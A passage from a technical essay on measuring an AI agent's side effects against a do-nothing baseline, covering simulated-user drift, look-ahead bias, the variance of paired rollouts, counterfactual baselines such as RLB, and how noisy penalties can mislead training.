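|---|---|---|
| Patient | 20% | 10% |
| Impatient | 60% | 50% |

Now suppose the model plays an impatient customer 70 per cent of the time after silence but 30 per cent of the time after a polite reply. In the idle branch, $0.3 \times 20 + 0.7 \times 60 = 48$ per cent of customers leave. In the acting branch, $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 50 = 22$ per cent leave. The agent appears to have reduced departures by 26 points, but 16 of those points come from the change in customers. Drift in the other direction could hide real harm. More rollouts would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

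To detect drift, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated users about things that the treatment couldn't have changed, such as their race or citizenship. Epidemiologists call these negative controls. If the answers depend on the treatment, the model is simulating different people under different treatments. The size of the shift is the total variation distance between the two sets of answers, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in how often each answer occurs.

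The experiments covered three settings and gave each simulated user only an age and a sex taken from a real person. In the first setting, a simulated survey respondent read one of two statements about border security and then said how high a priority reducing illegal immigration should be. In the other two, users talked for several turns with an assistant instructed to be positive or negative about a particular book or film, and then said how likely they were to read or watch it. The experiments used 100 users with 30 trials each for five models, and 10 users with 5 trials each for Gemini 3 Flash.

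Before any correction, answers to the control questions shifted substantially across models and settings, except that GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-4B barely changed in the film setting. Lin and colleagues suspect that models drift because they are good at inferring a coherent person, which would make stronger models more prone to it. They point out that these two models were also the worst at remembering their own characters' details after a conversation. But the pattern is inconsistent, because Gemma-3-4B drifted more than any other model in the survey.

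Some of the measured shift is due to chance, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. If a user is equally likely to answer yes or no to a question, the calculated average distance without any drift is about 0.10 with 30 trials per treatment and about 0.25 with 5. Averaging over many users doesn't remove this. Some of the survey's controls are also doubtful, because a statement about national security might well change a real person's answer to a control question about another policy, such as how to prioritise terrorism.

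Their remedy is to describe the person in more detail. After a round of trials, they ask the users for further details, pick one user's answers at random from the two treatments combined, and add those answers to the description used in both treatments. They then restart the trials, adding two details per round. The first details are region, income, education, marital status and religion, followed by answers to 20 questions related to the topic.

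In the survey, the shift shrank over the rounds, although for several models the first few demographic details made it larger. Adding religion and the questions about the topic reduced it more. The book and film results were mixed, with Gemma-4-31B improving clearly in both and GPT-OSS-20B hardly changing. The estimated treatment effects also changed during the early rounds and then settled, which suggests that drift had been distorting them.

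Lin and colleagues don't claim to have removed all the drift. Nobody can write down every trait, a model may not follow the ones in its instructions, and each added detail narrows the range of people in the simulation. Narrowing also makes the test easier to pass. If an added detail makes users give the same yes-or-no answer 90 per cent of the time instead of 50, the calculated distance due to chance alone falls from about 0.10 to 0.06, so part of the improvement might come from narrowing rather than from less drift.

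For the inbox, the designer should settle the customer's patience, history and reasons for writing before the fork, and put them in the hidden instructions that both branches copy. At noon the designer can fork each branch once more and ask the customer in the spare copy how long they have had an account, so that the question can't affect the answer to another. Lin and colleagues ask their questions in separate copies for the same reason.

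### When the customer's description contains the future

Designers often take those details from real conversations, which carries a different risk. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a common procedure in which researchers collect conversations between people and an existing assistant, have a language model summarise the user from each complete conversation, and train a simulator to write the user's side from that summary. But the summary depends on what the assistant did. A user may have been labelled "easily frustrated" because the assistant was unhelpful, and the simulator will then play a frustrated user even with a better assistant. Tennenholtz and colleagues call this look-ahead bias, because the simulated user's first message already reflects how the original conversation ended.

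They illustrate it with a shop assistant that recommends one of two items. Customers buy the good item 80 per cent of the time and the bad one 20 per cent. The old assistant recommended each equally often, so half of its customers bought something, and half of the recorded conversations are labelled "made a purchase". A new assistant always recommends the good item, and 80 per cent of real customers would buy it. The simulator still gives half its customers the label, and those customers buy whatever they are offered, so the new assistant scores 50 per cent.

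For a given label $\hat{z}$, each turn of the conversation contributes a factor to the error:

$$\frac{P(\hat{z} \mid \text{conversation before the assistant acts})}{P(\hat{z} \mid \text{conversation including what the assistant does})}$$

Both probabilities refer to the old assistant. In the shop, the factor for a purchase of the good item is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Multiplying the true rate of 80 per cent by this factor gives the simulator's rate of 50 per cent. The factor is 1 when the assistant's choice is independent of the label. In a longer conversation, the factors multiply.

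Tennenholtz and colleagues also prove that the mismatch between simulated and real users can become more erratic with every turn when the new assistant behaves differently from the old one. As a rough measure, they compared how much users' total word counts varied in simulated and human conversations. They trained simulators on conversations with nine shopping assistants and tested them with four unfamiliar ones. The standard simulator's variance was 1.76 times the human figure in two-turn conversations and 7.19 times in those of six or more turns.

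This is worrying for a do-nothing comparison because an agent that never replies differs from a recorded assistant about as much as an agent can. The same fault arises if the designer summarises the customer from the acting branch and then uses the summary in the idle branch. The description "was delighted with the quick refund" is wrong for a customer who hasn't had a refund, and even "cheerful and cooperative" may describe a mood that the refund partly caused.

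Tennenholtz and colleagues propose three ways to avoid it:

- *Use only traits that existed before the conversation.* The description can say that the customer has little patience, but not that the customer ends up angry. On a set of general chatbot conversations, where real users averaged 4.31 turns, a simulator trained on summaries of whole conversations averaged 7.37, and one trained on descriptions of users' mental traits averaged 5.19. The annotator worked out those traits from complete conversations, though, so some of the future may still have leaked in.
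- *Update the user's state at each turn, using only the conversation so far.* The simulator first generates the user's current mood and intention, then the message. It averaged 4.78 turns, and its messages were close to human length. It was less lifelike in other ways. It wrote highly detailed requests in 21.1 per cent of conversations (real users did so in 11.5 per cent) and refined its requests step by step in 30.2 per cent (real users, 48.4 per cent). The designer also gives up the power to choose how the conversation ends.
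- *Tell the simulator how the assistant behaves.* During training, the simulator sees the assistant's instructions as well as the description of the user. With an unfamiliar assistant that was extremely brief, real users wrote 11.7 words per turn. The standard simulator wrote 25.4, and one that knew the assistant's instructions wrote 13.2. Adding the turn-by-turn state brought this down to 11.8.

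The turn-by-turn state seems best suited to the inbox. The customer's mood at ten o'clock would reflect an hour of silence in the idle branch and the agent's email in the acting branch. Telling the simulator that the assistant never replies may work less well, because the tests covered only assistants that reply, and from such conversations a simulator can hardly learn how people react to silence.

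The remedy for user drift can introduce look-ahead bias. Lin and colleagues collect their extra details after the treatment, and one question for the book and film users is about their general mood that day. Choosing an answer at random from the two treatments avoids favouring either one. But a bad assistant can put a user in a bad mood, so writing the same mood into both descriptions would remove a real effect of the assistant along with the drift. A designer should hold constant only details that the agent couldn't have changed, and let the rest develop separately in each branch.

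The table sets out which differences each technique removes. "Different draws" refers to the random choice of tokens.

| Technique | Numerical variation | Different draws | User drift | Look-ahead bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant calculations | Yes, on the same hardware and software | No | No | No |
| A provider's seed setting | No | Unreliable | No | No |
| One stored reply for identical requests | Yes, until the requests differ | Yes, until the requests differ | No | No |
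| Gumbel-max noise for tokens | No | Yes, until the wording diverges | No | No |
| Shared noise for meanings | Partly, because changes in wording matter less | For the chosen labels only | No | No |
| Traits fixed before the fork | No | No | Partly | Yes, if no trait comes from later events |
| State updated at each turn | No | No | Untested | Yes |
| Simulator told how the agent behaves | No | No | Untested | Partly, and untested for an idle agent |

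## Variance of the estimated penalty and the number of rollouts it requires

However carefully a designer shares the noise between the two branches, their emails eventually diverge, so every comparison still depends partly on chance. Averaging over more rollouts reduces the effect of chance on the estimate of the expected difference. The number of rollouts needed depends on how much the difference varies across pairs of branches.

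### The variance of an average difference

As in the example of the ticket that the agent cannot affect, the difference for one pair has a variance equal to the two branches' variances, $\sigma^2_{\text{act}}$ and $\sigma^2_{\text{idle}}$, minus twice their covariance. The covariance appears because squaring the difference between the branches' deviations from their averages leaves a cross-product. If the designer runs $n$ pairs with fresh noise for each pair, the average difference $\bar{D}$ has variance

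$$\text{Var}(\bar{D}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{act}} + \sigma^2_{\text{idle}} - 2\,\text{Cov}(Y_{\text{act}}, Y_{\text{idle}})}{n}$$

The standard error of the estimated penalty is the square root of its variance, so halving the standard error takes four times as many pairs of rollouts. The same rule applies to benchmarks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a study by Bjarnason and others that tested coding agents on 500 software tasks. Detecting a gain of 2 percentage points took about 9 runs of the whole benchmark, and detecting a gain of 1 point took about 36.

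In an invented example, a customer closes their account with probability 0.35 if the agent acts and 0.30 if it does nothing. A yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which is 0.2275 for the acting branch and 0.21 for the do-nothing branch. If the draws are independent, the covariance is zero, so the variance of the difference is the sum of these, 0.4375. For a standard error of 0.025, the designer needs $0.4375 / 0.025^2 = 700$ pairs of rollouts.

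Shared noise reduces the variance most when one threshold draw decides both outcomes. The customer leaves in both branches 30 per cent of the time and only in the acting branch 5 per cent of the time. The difference between branches is therefore 1 for 5 per cent of pairs and 0 for the rest. Its variance is $0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.0475$, so 76 pairs are enough. The covariance is 0.195, the largest possible given each branch's probability of the customer leaving.

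Much of this saving disappears if the noise is slightly out of step:

| Covariance achieved, as a share of the largest possible | Variance of one difference | Pairs for a standard error of 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| None (independent draws) | 0.4375 | 700 |
| Half | 0.2425 | 388 |
| Nine tenths | 0.0865 | 138 |
| All | 0.0475 | 76 |

If the covariance between paired rollouts falls by a tenth, the number of pairs required nearly doubles. The covariance will probably fall by more than that when the language-model customers in the two rollouts read different emails.

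Even with a standard error of 0.025, the true effect of 0.05 is only two standard errors from zero, so a conventional significance test would miss it about half the time. The designer would need about 1,370 independent pairs to detect it 80% of the time, or 149 pairs with the best shared noise.

Training is even harder, because each episode's penalty is usually computed from a single pair of rollouts. The average effect is 0.05, while the standard deviation of one difference is 0.66 with independent draws and 0.22 with the best shared noise. A single penalty therefore gives the agent little information, and the effect is visible only across many episodes.

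### Dividing a fixed budget

With independent draws, the number of acting rollouts, $n_{\text{act}}$, need not equal the number of idle ones, $n_{\text{idle}}$. The variance of the estimated difference is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{act}}}{n_{\text{act}}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{idle}}}{n_{\text{idle}}}$$

Let $c_{\text{act}}$ and $c_{\text{idle}}$ be the costs of one rollout of each kind. The best split is the one at which a little more spending reduces the variance equally on either side, which gives

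$$\frac{n_{\text{act}}}{n_{\text{idle}}} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{act}}}{\sigma_{\text{idle}}} \sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{idle}}}{c_{\text{act}}}}$$

In the account example the two standard deviations are nearly the same, so the best split is close to half and half if acting and idle rollouts take equal compute. If an acting rollout takes four times as much compute as an idle one, the designer should run about twice as many idle rollouts as acting ones. With 539 acting and 1,035 idle rollouts, the total compute equals that of about 3,190 idle rollouts, compared with 3,500 for running 700 of each. The saving is only 9 per cent, so an equal split is a reasonable default unless the two kinds of rollout take very unequal compute.

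Training already produces the acting rollouts, so the designer only has to decide how many idle rollouts to add. Comparing one acting rollout with the average of $k$ independent idle rollouts gives a variance of $0.2275 + 0.21/k$. Using four idle rollouts instead of one reduces the variance from 0.4375 to 0.28, but adding more can never bring it below 0.2275. A single idle rollout with the best shared noise reduces it to 0.0475. Improving the match between the branches is therefore usually worth doing before adding more idle rollouts.

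### One idle rollout for a whole group

Many training methods start a group of $m$ agent runs from the same state, and it is tempting to compare them all with one idle rollout. With independent draws, the average difference for the group then has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{act}}}{m} + \sigma^2_{\text{idle}}$$

Adding agent runs shrinks only the first term. In the account example, the standard error stays at about 0.46 whether the group contains 64 runs or 64,000. Reducing it to 0.025 would take at least 336 separate idle rollouts, even with unlimited agent runs.

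The second term stays because every run in the group receives the same error. If the customer in the idle rollout happens to close the account, each agent run's difference is one lower than if that customer had stayed. Some training methods score each run relative to the others in its group. Subtracting the same number from every run doesn't change these relative scores, so the idle rollout has no effect on training with those methods.

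The error matters if the penalty is an absolute difference. Taking the absolute value also introduces a bias. If the customer leaves in the shared idle rollout, every agent run in which the customer stays is penalised, and the whole group pushes training in the same wrong direction. Giving each agent run its own idle rollout lets these errors partly cancel within the group, but requires $m-1$ extra rollouts.

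Sharing one noise draw across the whole group causes a similar problem. In the account example, all 64 agent runs would have the same threshold draw, so either all or none would differ from the idle run. Together they would provide no more information about the average effect than a single pair of runs.

### Longer rollouts

If the outcome is a total, such as the number of tickets answered, every additional hour adds noise. Let $\delta_t$ be the difference between the branches in hour $t$. Over $T$ hours,

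$$\text{Var}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t\Big) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{Var}(\delta_t) + 2\sum_{s<t} \text{Cov}(\delta_s, \delta_t)$$

Suppose ten tickets arrive each hour and the colleague answers each with probability 0.5. If the two branches are independent, the difference between them in tickets answered per hour has variance 5. If the hours are also independent of one another, the difference in total tickets answered has variance 15 after a three-hour morning and 200 after a 40-hour week. But if the agent's email led to one extra answer, its effect is one ticket in both cases. Measuring that effect with a standard error of 0.5 takes 60 pairs of rollouts for the morning and 800 for the week.

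The hourly differences may not be independent. A colleague who falls behind on Monday may stay behind until Friday, so the differences tend to have the same sign and their covariances increase the total variance. In the worst case, the variance grows with the square of the rollout's length, and a week-long rollout would need 32,000 pairs.

The variance of a yes-or-no outcome can't exceed 0.25 in either branch, however long the rollout lasts, but a longer rollout weakens the covariance between the branches. In Klein and colleagues' HIV simulation, for example, the saving for infections averted fell from 24-fold to 1.4-fold over 45 years. For the closed account, weaker covariance would raise the number of pairs needed from 76 back towards 700.

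Giving less weight to later hours limits the growth in variance. If each hour counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the variance of the weekly total stays below 26.4 instead of reaching 200. But damage appearing in the last hour of the week then gets less than 2 per cent of the weight of damage in the first, so this method suits harm that appears quickly.

Errors made by simulated services can also accumulate over a run. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service environment built for PayPal in which language models play the user and the tools and track the account's state. The state tracker rereads the whole run at each step, instead of updating its previous answer, to avoid this accumulation. With a complete scenario description, the tools invented information in 1.33 per cent of runs. At that rate, about 2.6 per cent of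 branch pairs would contain at least one such error, which is not negligible when the agent's effect is 5 percentage points.

### Counterfactual returns as baselines

Kim and colleagues analyse when shared noise makes learning less noisy. They use policy-gradient training, which multiplies the return $G$ (the total reward after an action) by a vector $z$, the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to make that action more likely. Actions followed by high returns become more likely, even when the high return was due to luck. To reduce this noise, the method subtracts a baseline $b$ from the return, giving $(G-b)z$.

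A common way to get a baseline is REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, or RLOO. It starts $m$ runs from the same state, each with its own noise, and uses the average return of the other runs as the baseline for each one. REINFORCE Look Back, or RLB, changes where the other runs come from:

1. Run the agent in the environment and record what happens.
2. At a chosen step, draw $m-1$ new actions from the agent's current policy.
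3. Work out how each of these runs would have gone with the noise of the recorded run, drawing any later actions from the policy as well.
4. For each of the $m$ runs, subtract the average return of the others.
5. Multiply each result by that run's $z$ and average over the group.

Adding the same amount to every return in the group leaves the result unchanged, so luck that shifts all the returns equally does not affect it.

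Kim and colleagues prove that the RLB gradient is correct on average under four conditions:

- The noise at each step is independent of the noise at other steps and of the agent's own random choices.
- Changing the policy does not change the distribution of the noise.
- The counterfactual runs are exact.
- Each counterfactual run draws its own actions afresh.

The proof uses the fact that $z$ averages to zero. A run's baseline $b$ depends on the environment's noise and the other runs' action draws, which are independent of the run's own action. The product $bz$ therefore also averages to zero, so subtracting it adds no bias.

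If a customer's patience stays the same all morning and the agent doesn't know how patient the customer is, treating that patience as noise would break the first condition. Kim and colleagues leave such hidden, lasting variables to future work. A designer who copies the patience value into both branches at least doesn't have to infer it from the recorded run.

Rerunning the environment with the same noise is often impossible, so Kim and colleagues also train models to predict the counterfactual runs. The resulting bias is at most the model's average error in predicted return times the largest possible length of $z$.

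### Luck and its interaction with the action

Whether RLB lowers the variance depends on the kind of noise. Write the return as $G(\epsilon, u)$, where $\epsilon$ stands for the random draws behind the agent's actions and $u$ for the environment's noise. Kim and colleagues define

$$V(u) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}[G(\epsilon, u)], \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{luck}} = \text{Var}_u\, V(u), \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{inter}} = \sup_{\epsilon} \text{Var}_u\big(G(\epsilon,u) - V(u)\big)$$

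$V(u)$ is the agent's average return under a particular draw of noise. Its variance measures environmental luck, such as a flood of complaints in the inbox that lowers the return by the same amount whatever the agent does. The second variance measures how much the effect of an action changes with the noise. A refund outage contributes to this variance because it lowers the return only if the agent tries to pay refunds.

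For exact counterfactuals, the main theorem states that

$$\text{Cov}(\hat{g}_{\text{RLOO}}) - \text{Cov}(\hat{g}_{\text{RLB}}) \succeq \frac{(\sigma_{\text{luck}} - \sigma_{\text{inter}})^2 - (m+4)\,\sigma^2_{\text{inter}}}{m-1}\; \mathbb{E}[zz^{\top}]$$

where $\hat{g}$ is the estimated gradient from one group, and $A \succeq B$ means that $A$ has at least as much variance as $B$ in every direction. RLB is therefore no noisier than RLOO whenever

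$$\sigma_{\text{luck}} \geq \big(1 + \sqrt{m+4}\big)\,\sigma_{\text{inter}}$$

For groups of four, the factor is $1 + \sqrt{8}$, or about 3.83, so the variance from luck must be nearly 15 times the variance from the interaction. It must be larger still for RLB to beat a method that is given the exact average return, because that method doesn't have to estimate its baseline from a group.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a small example shows how conservative it is. The agent chooses $a = 1$ or $a = -1$ and receives $\lambda w + a(u + \mu)$, where $w$ and $u$ are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and $\mu$ makes one action slightly better on average. Here $w$ is pure luck of size $\lambda$, and $u$ is pure interaction of size 1. For groups of four, Kim and colleagues calculate that RLB and RLOO should have equal variance at $\lambda = 1.58$, and their simulation matches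 this. With no luck ($\lambda = 0$), RLB had 3.45 times the variance of RLOO. At $\lambda = 3$, still below the 3.83 that the condition requires, it had 0.35 times the variance.

The effect on learning was smaller. Without luck, the probability of choosing the better action at the end of training was 0.835 with RLB and 0.855 with RLOO. At $\lambda = 3$, it fell to 0.790 with RLOO and stayed at 0.835 with RLB.

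RLB does worse without luck because the whole group shares one draw of $u$. If that draw favours the worse action, all four runs make that action look better. A larger group would still share one draw, so only more recorded runs with fresh noise help.

### Results in bandits and the Dinosaur game

The first main experiment is a bandit, a problem with a single decision. The agent sees a number $c$ from −10 to 10, chooses a number $a$ from the same range, and receives $\sigma^2 - (c - a - u)^2$, where $u$ is normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best choice is $a = c$, which earns zero on average. Kim and colleagues measured the variance of the gradient for an agent that chooses uniformly at random, with 256 trials per estimate. (REINFORCE is the basic method, without a baseline.)

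| Noise level $\sigma$ | REINFORCE | RLOO | RLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.8 | 70.6 | 70.6 |
| 30 | 21,122 | 18,794 | 1,551 |
| 60 | 301,493 | 268,276 | 5,989 |

At $\sigma = 30$, luck is only 2.1 to 2.3 times the interaction, depending on $c$ (calculated from the published formulas). That is well below 3.83, but RLB still cut the variance twelvefold. After ten million trials at this noise level, the average reward was −15.0 for RLB with groups of four and −38.9 for RLOO. At $\sigma = 60$, the averages were −25.5 and −56.9.

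Kim and colleagues also varied the group size with the budget fixed at 256 trials. At $\sigma = 30$, RLB's variance was 2,155 for groups of two, about 1,540 for groups of four or eight, and 4,242 for groups of 64. RLOO's variance kept falling as the groups grew, from 28,102 to 14,394. Many small groups are therefore better than a few large ones for a designer who shares noise.

The multi-agent experiment more closely resembles an inbox with colleagues. Each of $K$ agents faces its own bandit, but all receive the same reward, which depends on the sum of everyone's errors, so the other agents' choices add noise to each agent's reward. With exact reruns and groups of four, one round requires $1 + 3K$ interactions, or 181 for 60 agents. RLB generally beat RLOO, but an older method that learns its baseline from hindsight beat RLB when both had the same number of interactions. Replacing the reruns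 with a learned counterfactual model reduced the requirement to one real interaction per round, and RLB then beat the older method.

Kim and colleagues also tested difference rewards, which in their usual form compare the shared reward with what it would have been had one agent taken a fixed default action. This is the closest these experiments come to a do-nothing baseline. Difference rewards required $1 + K$ interactions per round. After ten million interactions, RLB outperformed them with 8 and 20 agents and performed about as well with 60.

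In the Dinosaur game built into the Chrome browser, obstacles arrive at random, and the agent must jump, duck or stand still. Over 15 training runs, agents trained with RLB hit 3.29 per cent of obstacles (standard deviation 0.36), compared with 7.31 per cent for RLOO (standard deviation 14.21). RLOO's large standard deviation means that a few of its runs failed badly, so the averages exaggerate the typical gap. PPO, a standard training method with a learned baseline, did as well as RLB, at 3.27 per cent. When RLB used a learned counterfactual model instead of the real game, its agents hit 3.77 per cent.

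At three points in training, RLB's gradient variance in the game was lower than RLOO's by factors of 1.4, 2.5 and 2.3, far less than the 45-fold reduction in the noisiest bandit. In RiverSwim, a small test in which an agent swims against a current, shared noise did not consistently reduce variance under a random policy, but reduced it about twofold under a nearly optimal one. A designer of a support inbox should plan on a reduction closer to twofold than to 45-fold until a pilot shows otherwise.

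### What carries over to a do-nothing baseline

RLB compares an action with other actions the agent might have taken, not with inaction. Its baseline is the agent's usual performance under the same noise, so if the agent always damages the inbox, comparing a run with the baseline doesn't reveal the damage. The baseline only reduces the variance of the gradient estimate, and the reward must still include a penalty for the damage.

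The cancellation of luck does carry over, and it has a simple condition. If $I$ is the outcome of one idle rollout, then

$$\text{Var}(G - I) < \text{Var}(G) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \text{Cov}(G, I) > \tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(I)$$

An idle rollout with independent noise has zero covariance with the agent's run, so subtracting it always increases the variance. In the account example, it raises the variance from 0.2275 to 0.4375, while the best shared noise lowers it to 0.0475.

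The factor of 3.83 doesn't carry over to do-nothing baselines, because it applies to groups of runs that all follow the agent's own policy. Doing nothing may be very different from what the agent usually does. For example, an outage of the refund service affects every run of an agent that always pays refunds, but not an idle branch in which nobody calls the service. In such cases, the interaction between noise and action is likely to be larger than in the Dinosaur game. A pilot of a few dozen pairs gives a rough estimate of the covariance.

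The proof of unbiasedness doesn't carry over to an absolute or truncated penalty either.

One of the Dinosaur experiments also shows a risk of inferring the noise from the acting branch instead of saving it. A small classifier could identify the agent's original action from the inferred noise alone 98 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by guessing. The leak did little harm there, because the predicted counterfactual frames showed no detectable trace of the action. In a do-nothing comparison, however, such a leak could let the agent's action influence the baseline it is compared with.

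### How much identical runs differ

For a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$, two independent runs disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is also the variance of the difference between their outcomes. A published rate of disagreement between identical runs can therefore serve as the variance in the formula for the number of pairs.

The τ-bench family of customer-service benchmarks uses a related measure, pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all $k$ repeated runs of a task. Averaged over tasks, the within-task variance in success is pass^1 minus pass^2. With hypothetical values of 80 per cent for pass^1 and 70 per cent for pass^2, this variance would be 0.10, and two runs under identical conditions would have different outcomes on an average of 20 per cent of tasks. This variance includes randomness from both the agent and the simulated user.

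A newer benchmark, *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), measures how consistently a model plays a user. It gives models detailed personal profiles and checks whether their choices fit, for example whether a model playing a vegan refuses salmon. Two GPT-6 models were each run three times on 2,460 tasks. Their overall pass rates were stable, with standard deviations of at most 2.0 percentage points, but on individual tasks two identical runs disagreed between 8.0 and 25.7 per cent of the time.

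Conversations were the least repeatable. Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.46 and 0.47 for the two models in chat, and 0.63 to 0.75 on websites and in desktop software. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the unscripted conversation partner. But a language model judged the chats, while code checked most of the other results, so some of the extra disagreement may come from the judge.

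*WatchPoint* (2026), which tests coding agents with simulated users, happens to contain a placebo comparison. The simulated user speaks only after the agent's first attempt has failed, so any difference between first attempts with and without the user is noise. Even at temperature 0, 113 of 980 tasks changed between pass and fail on the first attempt. The same comparison with another coding model gave 104 of 820.

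*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports repeated runs of a small coding agent, again without simulated users. Variation within tasks gave a standard deviation of 5.2 successes in 512 runs, which implies that two identical runs have different outcomes about 10.6 per cent of the time. The last column of the table is calculated assuming independent draws.

| Setting | Identical runs that disagree | Pairs for a standard error of 0.025 |
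|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, most repeatable case | 8.0% | 128 |
| *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* | 10.6% | 169 |
| *WatchPoint*, first model | 11.5% | 184 |
| *WatchPoint*, second model | 12.7% | 203 |
| Huang and colleagues, least repeatable case | 25.7% | 411 |

For a mixed set of inbox scenarios, a reasonable first guess for the variance of the difference between two independent idle runs is about 0.1 to 0.25. The upper end, which fits conversational scenarios, is the safer choice.

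An average across scenarios can be a poor guide to how much a single scenario varies. In *Contain, Conform, Compare*, 93 of the 128 tasks ended the same way in all eight runs, so the other 35 accounted for all the measured variation. Two runs of the same task among those 35 would end differently about 39 per cent of the time (our calculation), close to the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss. Similarly, the overall score in *AgentLens* (2026) had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale over five runs, but 16 of its 32 combinations of scenario and persona passed in some runs and failed in others.

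Measuring the outcome can also add noise. *Socio-Foundation* (2026) reports standard deviations below 0.6 points over five repeats for a model that simulates individual people. One of its automatic scores varied even when the evaluation scored a fixed reference instead of a newly generated conversation. In *AgentLens*, formal checks of whether the agent had finished the task accounted for 60.5 per cent of the variance, more than any other component. For records such as a refund or a closed account, reading the database directly avoids noise from the judge.

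A minority of saved states produces most of the variation, so a designer can reduce the number of rollouts by identifying those states in a pilot and concentrating the rollouts on them. If 35 of 128 states were equally uncertain and the rest completely predictable, this would cut the rollouts needed for a given precision to about 27 per cent of what an equal spread requires. But a small pilot can miss rare damage. If an incident has a 5 per cent chance of occurring in each run, eight runs will miss it about two times out of three, so even states that look predictable need some do-nothing rollouts.

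## How baseline noise becomes blame or credit, and how to correct for it

An agent in training receives a penalty for each episode, and each penalty is partly luck. The luck can come from a single unrepresentative idle run, from using a distance measure, from running many checks, or from actions that make the environment noisier. Some of these only slow learning, but others teach the agent the wrong behaviour. Most of what follows about learned behaviour is reasoning from formulas. The few relevant experiments used a grid game, a toy gambling problem and a curve-fitting task, and none included language-model actors.

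### A lucky or unlucky idle run

Suppose, as an invented example, that a customer complains by noon with probability 0.2 whatever the agent does, and that the two branches use independent random draws. In 16 per cent of pairs (0.2 × 0.8), the customer complains only in the acting branch, and the agent receives spurious blame. In another 16 per cent, the customer complains only in the idle branch, and the agent receives spurious credit for preventing a complaint.

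With a signed difference, blame and credit cancel over many episodes, so the noise only slows training. A losses-only penalty ignores the credit, so an agent with no effect loses 0.16 points per episode on average.

Krakovna and colleagues discuss a room where a human walks in and knocks over a vase 10 per cent of the time. They want the agent to leave the human alone in those cases and to avoid breaking the vase in the rest. With an independent idle run as the baseline, an agent that does nothing would be blamed for the human's accident in 9 per cent of episodes (0.1 × 0.9), and an agent that always smashes the vase would escape blame in 10 per cent. They therefore prefer a baseline with the same random seed, though they add that it is unclear how to arrange one outside a simulation.

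If a designer runs the idle branch once per saved state and reuses the result throughout training, the error that a shared idle run causes in one group of agent runs becomes permanent. Suppose the stored run contains the complaint. If the penalty is an absolute difference, an agent that provokes the customer every time has a penalty of 0, while an agent that does nothing averages 0.8. Under a losses-only penalty, the agent could provoke that customer without being penalized. Doing a new idle run in each episode prevents this.

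### The penalty that remains when the agent has no effect

The average distance between two branches depends on their coupling, and unless they share all their noise it stays above zero even when the agent changes nothing. For an outcome such as the number of hours a ticket stays open, a simple formula gives the size of this floor. If the difference $D$ between the branches is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, then

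$$\mathbb{E}|D| = s\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80\,s, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\max(D, 0)] = s/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.40\,s$$

The first is the average absolute penalty and the second is the average losses-only penalty.

Averaging more idle runs reduces the noise in the comparison only to a limited extent. If every run has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the designer compares one agent run with the average of $k$ independent idle runs, the difference has standard deviation $s = \sigma\sqrt{1 + 1/k}$, which stays above $\sigma$ however large $k$ is.

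| Idle runs averaged | Average absolute penalty with no effect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13σ |
| 4 | 0.89σ |
| 16 | 0.82σ |
| Unlimited | 0.80σ |

Even unlimited idle runs lower the floor by only about 29 per cent, because the agent's own run still contains noise. To lower it further, the designer has to average the agent's runs too, before taking the distance. With 100 runs of each kind, the floor falls to 0.11σ.

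A floor that is the same for every action does not change the agent's choices, since it lowers every action's score equally. But the noise also hides small effects, so the penalty gives the agent little reason to avoid minor harm. If the agent's true effect is a tenth of $s$, the average absolute penalty rises by only 0.004$s$, about 4 per cent of the effect. A true effect equal to $s$ raises it by 0.37$s$. The penalty comes close to the true size of the damage only when the effect is several times larger than the noise.

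A constant floor also stops being harmless when the agent can influence the number of comparisons. If the designer applies the penalty at every step, each additional step subtracts another 0.80$s$ from the agent's score even if its actions have no effect, so the agent can lose fewer points by finishing early.

### Many records and many false alarms

Suppose the designer checks 50 independent fields in the company's records, and each check has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The probability of at least one false alarm is

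$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$$

so 92 per cent of runs contain something to blame on an agent that did nothing. The average is 2.5 alarms per run. In a real inbox the fields would be related, since a refund usually closes a ticket as well. False alarms would then cluster in fewer runs, but the average would still be 2.5.

If the penalty adds up the alarms, those 2.5 points are about the same for every action and don't change which action is best. But the number of false alarms varies, with a standard deviation of about 1.5, which makes it hard to learn from a real effect. A side effect that is certain to trigger one check adds only 0.95 alarms on average.

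A penalty based on the largest difference behaves worse. Armstrong and Levinstein's measure takes the largest change over millions of measurements, and a designer would have to estimate each change from samples. The largest of 50 independent normal differences averages about 2.25 standard deviations even when the agent has no effect. Noise of that size would often hide a real effect of one standard deviation in one field. If some fields are noisier than others, the noisiest usually determines the penalty, regardless of its importance.

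### Noise that depends on the action

Noise harms training most when it varies with what the agent does. Suppose the outcome is the number of hours the colleague spends on a customer's case, and its standard deviation is 1 hour if the agent leaves the customer alone and 2 hours if the agent writes to them, because a conversation can go many ways. The average is the same either way. With independent draws, the average absolute penalty is 1.13 for leaving the customer alone and 1.78 for writing. The agent will therefore send an email only if doing so earns 0.65 more points than silence. Over many episodes, it would learn to avoid people, even though writing to them does no harm on average.

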